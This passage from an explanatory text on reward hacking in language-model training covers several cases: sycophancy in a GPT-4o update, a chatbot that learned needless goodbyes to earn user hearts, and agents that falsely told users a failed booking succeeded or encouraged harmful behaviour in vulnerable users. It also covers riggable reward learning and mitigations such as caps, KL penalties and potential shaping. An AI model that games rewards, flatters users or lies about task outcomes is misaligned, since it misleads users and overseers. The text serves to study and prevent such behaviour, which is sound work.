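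Reflection, an AI company, had a similar problem when it trained its Beam model to follow instructions about length, format and vocabulary. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model rewarded only for passing a program's checks learned to pass them without doing what the user asked. For example, an answer can stay under 50 words by leaving out what the user wanted to know. Reflection therefore rewarded an answer only if it passed the program's check and a language model judged that it addressed the request.

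Reward hacking can happen without training a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an automated search for better prompts. One revised prompt raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the model to copy the expected vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

### The errors of a learned reward model

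A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still give a few bad ones very high scores. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, so it tends to make these bad ones more common. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that earns them a higher score than any sound answer. If a developer samples four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be flawed about 4% of the time. With 64 answers, this rises to about 47%.

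The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic experiment on exploiting a learned reward, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. They optimised answers against an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a stronger one. Beyond some point, more optimisation lowered the stronger model's scores, whether they trained a policy or picked the best of many samples.

This decline is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. Errors matter when they favour some kinds of answer over others. For instance, many reward models favour long answers, and the policy can easily write longer ones.

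Beam's developers dealt with several such errors. Their first recipe for training a more helpful model raised its conversation scores at first, but the scores collapsed once the policy began to exploit the reward model. The final recipe used a stronger reward model and subtracted points for length.

Another error arose when Reflection tried to train the model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer. A judge scored confident correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, refusals to guess, hedged wrong answers and confident wrong answers. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, so the policy learned to exploit the wording. Reflection replaced the scale with 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and counted hedged answers as declining. Answering now has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has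 a better than even chance of being right.

### Pleasing the person who gives the reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model on real users' reactions to Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, testing each on at least a million real prompts.

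| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the highest weight said goodbye after every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

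The reward model predicted users' reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained on hearts. Users also gave more hearts to the versions trained on its predictions, although some of the increase may have come from needless goodbyes. The main problem was that a heart is a poor measure of how much a reply helped, which a more accurate predictor would not have fixed.

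OpenAI encountered a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, but it did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

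The tests before release had mostly looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. User ratings had helped train the model, so users' approval in the trial was weak evidence that the training had worked. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

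Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to study how agents exploit user feedback. In one task, users asked the agent to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users rated the agent badly when it admitted the error. They couldn't see the tool's output, so the agent learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

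In another task, users talked to the agent about problems such as drug use, and some rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the agent learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. These users were fairly easy to spot in the experiment because their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but real users may give fewer clues.

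Agents can also exploit simulated users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with an agent's mistakes, so that the agent learns to win their approval instead of completing the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared agents trained with two versions of the same simulator, one giving very predictable replies and the other more varied ones. The agent trained with predictable replies kept scoring well with its own simulator but got worse when other models played the user. It had apparently learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from that one simulator. More varied replies prevented most of this.

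Some of Beam's training tasks with simulated users required the agent to ask follow-up questions, because the user did not give all the details at the start. After this training, the agent also asked needless questions in ordinary conversations. Since the questions were useful in the original tasks, the agent was overusing a good habit more than exploiting a flaw. Han and colleagues' chatbot changed in the opposite direction, towards ending conversations, because doing so earned more hearts.

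Reflection added two graders to its reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Without the second grader, the model might have avoided the first penalty by leaving out useful material. The ordinary score is multiplied by a factor from each grader. If an answer scores 0.8 and a needless question carries a factor of 0.7, the reward falls to 0.56. Reflection based the size of each penalty on how often the grader's objections matched human labels. It reports that follow-up questions and requests for clarification became less common, but gives no figures.

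### When the agent can influence what is learned

A further danger arises when a system learns the reward while the agent is acting, because the agent may be able to change what the system learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this gives the agent an incentive to steer the learning. They treat the learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability, P(R | h), after a complete history h of actions and observations. For a policy π, the expected learned reward function is:

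Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

A reward-learning process is *unriggable* if every policy leads to the same expected reward function from any point in the history onwards, and *riggable* otherwise.

Suppose the shop's system uses a customer's latest message to infer what she wants. She wants a new address and a larger jacket. The agent gets the address right 90% of the time and both changes right 40% of the time. It can attempt both changes or first ask, "Shall I just update the address, so your parcel isn't delayed?" The customer says yes, and the system infers that she wants only the address changed. Asking this extra question reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

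| Action | Score if the goal is both changes | Score if the goal is the address only | Goal the system learns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts both changes | 0.4 | 0.9 | Both changes | 0.4 |
| Asks the leading question, then changes the address | −0.1 | 0.8 | Address only | 0.8 |

The leading question is the worse action under either goal, but it earns twice the reward because it changes the goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses an action that is certain to be worse under every possible goal. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions makes the best policy choose such an action.

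In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. The mother would say banker and the father doctor, so the child asks the mother. In a grid version, the agent went to ask her even though it could predict her answer, because only an actual answer settled the goal. In another version, both parents would have said doctor. The agent avoided them, stayed undecided between the two goals and went for the banker's money. It valued this plan at 4.9 points, but its score for the correct goal was −0.1. A customer service agent could similarly avoid asking a question if the honest answer would make its task harder.

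An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the expected reward function stays the same. But the agent will choose to lose, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

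Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can meet this standard if it uses what people would have said under a fixed default policy, not what they say in response to the agent. In the shop, the system could take the goal from the customer's first message, which she writes before the agent says anything. But that message may leave out something she wants, and she may later change her mind for her own reasons. They acknowledge that a process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants live corrections therefore has to accept some risk of rigging.

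The theory assumes an agent that plans for the reward it will eventually learn. Ordinary training of language models doesn't directly reward an action for changing the reward model in a later update. But the incentive exists within a conversation if the user's reply helps determine the score. Williams and colleagues observed something close to rigging in the booking task. After the tool had failed, the agent sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. A user who gave up the trip no longer had a reason to complain about the failed booking.

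### Anchors, caps and penalties

Verifying the outcome is the most direct safeguard. A program could check the booking system and fail an agent that lied about a booking, even if the user was pleased. But it also matters how the designer combines the outcome with other signals. The search model in *What Broke & Why* got points for correct answers, but it could earn enough from the other terms to make up for wrong ones. A more reliable design gives credit for style or customer reactions only after the agent passes the outcome check. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for hearts, which would count only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test it.

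Another option is to cap the learned term, as *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* does with its weight of 0.5 on users' reactions. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was effective at limiting hacking. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, though the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. A cap also offers little protection when all attempts at a task have the same outcome, because only the capped term then distinguishes them.

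Developers also often penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started from. The penalty is usually a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a bad habit appears in 1% of answers and raises the reward by 0.5. With a KL penalty weighted by β = 0.1, its odds increase by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, and it ends up in 60% of answers. With β = 0.5, it ends up in only 2.7%. But the penalty would hold back an equally rare good habit just as much, because it measures only how far the policy has moved. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say goodbye even though they used a KL penalty.

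A developer can also retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that repeated retraining slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time. Reflection collected new human labels every two weeks and found that, as Beam improved, people's priorities shifted from complete answers toward focused ones. A reward model trained only on the early labels would have kept rewarding completeness.

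*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one. An answer that exploits a flaw in one reward gains little if the others lack that flaw. The method helps less if all the rewards share the flaw, as might happen with reward models that all score long answers too highly.

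Some bad habits can be caught before they spread. Reflection measured how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured it. If π is the share of answers with the behaviour, and g is its reward advantage in standard deviations, the log-odds of the behaviour change at a rate proportional to:

g · π · (1 − π)

This rate is about 25 times higher for a behaviour that appears in half of all answers than for one with the same advantage that appears in 1%. A rare hack can therefore spread slowly for a long time and then take over quickly. The formula, with one constant fitted to a single earlier run, correctly predicted whether unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. It works only for behaviours that developers have thought to measure.

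### A reward model that held up

In *CodeScaler* (February 2026), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues show that a learned reward doesn't have to fail under longer training. Their reward model scores programs without running them. They trained a policy using real tests, then collected about 52,600 pairs of programs it had written, each with one that passed every test and one that failed. They added correct-looking programs for the wrong problem as bad examples, so that a policy could not earn a high score with irrelevant code.

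During training, a program with invalid syntax gets a reward of 0, and every valid program gets a positive reward. The table gives the share of attempts that solved a problem, averaged over four programming benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Running the tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.3% | 35.1% |
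| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

When Zhu and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter model's training from 250 to 650 steps, its CodeScaler score and success rate on real tests both kept rising. On a larger set of problems, by contrast, training with SkyworkRM collapsed and results with AceCodeRM got steadily worse.

CodeScaler had several advantages in this experiment. Its labels came from reliable tests, and Zhu and colleagues kept a small KL penalty because it helped stability. The 650-step run also used the same problem collection and starting model that had supplied CodeScaler's training data, so it was a better test of long training than of unfamiliar answers. CodeScaler improved results on other problem collections too, but Zhu and colleagues report no equally long runs on them.

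The reward model still had a weakness that a policy might exploit. Wrong programs it ranked first in their group were 28% longer than correct programs it ranked first. It preferred the correct program in 87.9% of pairs, so such errors could matter. Judgments of tact have no comparable test, because nobody can label 52,600 pairs for tact by running a program.

### What a potential can and cannot repair

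Potential-based shaping protects the task against a wrong potential. Suppose the designer treats a customer's agreement as a sign of progress and gives it a potential of 0.5. The leading question always gets her agreement, while attempting both changes does not. This time the task reward is fixed and requires both changes, the extra question carries no penalty, and γ = 1.

| Action | Task reward only | With a bonus of 0.5 for agreement | With agreement as a potential of 0.5 |
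|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts both changes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asks the leading question, then changes the address | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If her agreement adds a plain bonus to the reward, the agent does better by asking the leading question. If her agreement is used as a potential instead, the agent gains 0.5 when she agrees and loses 0.5 when the conversation ends. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent therefore never gains overall from asking the leading question, although the wrong potential can still slow learning.

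The same property would have made a potential useless to Han and colleagues, who wanted the chatbot's behaviour to change in ways that users liked, even where the helpfulness and safety rewards did not require it. A potential based on predicted hearts could not have made a warm reply better than a cold one that was equally helpful and safe.

For the same reason, a potential cannot repair a wrong task reward. Suppose the shop's database check gives a reward of 1 for the right changes, whether or not the agent has verified the customer's identity. If γ is slightly below 1, skipping verification earns a little more because success comes a turn earlier. The designer could add a potential of 0.2 for verifying the customer's identity, but the agent would lose it at the end of the episode, and skipping verification would still be the best policy. To make verification worthwhile, the designer has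 to change the task reward, for example by counting any order changed without it as a failure.
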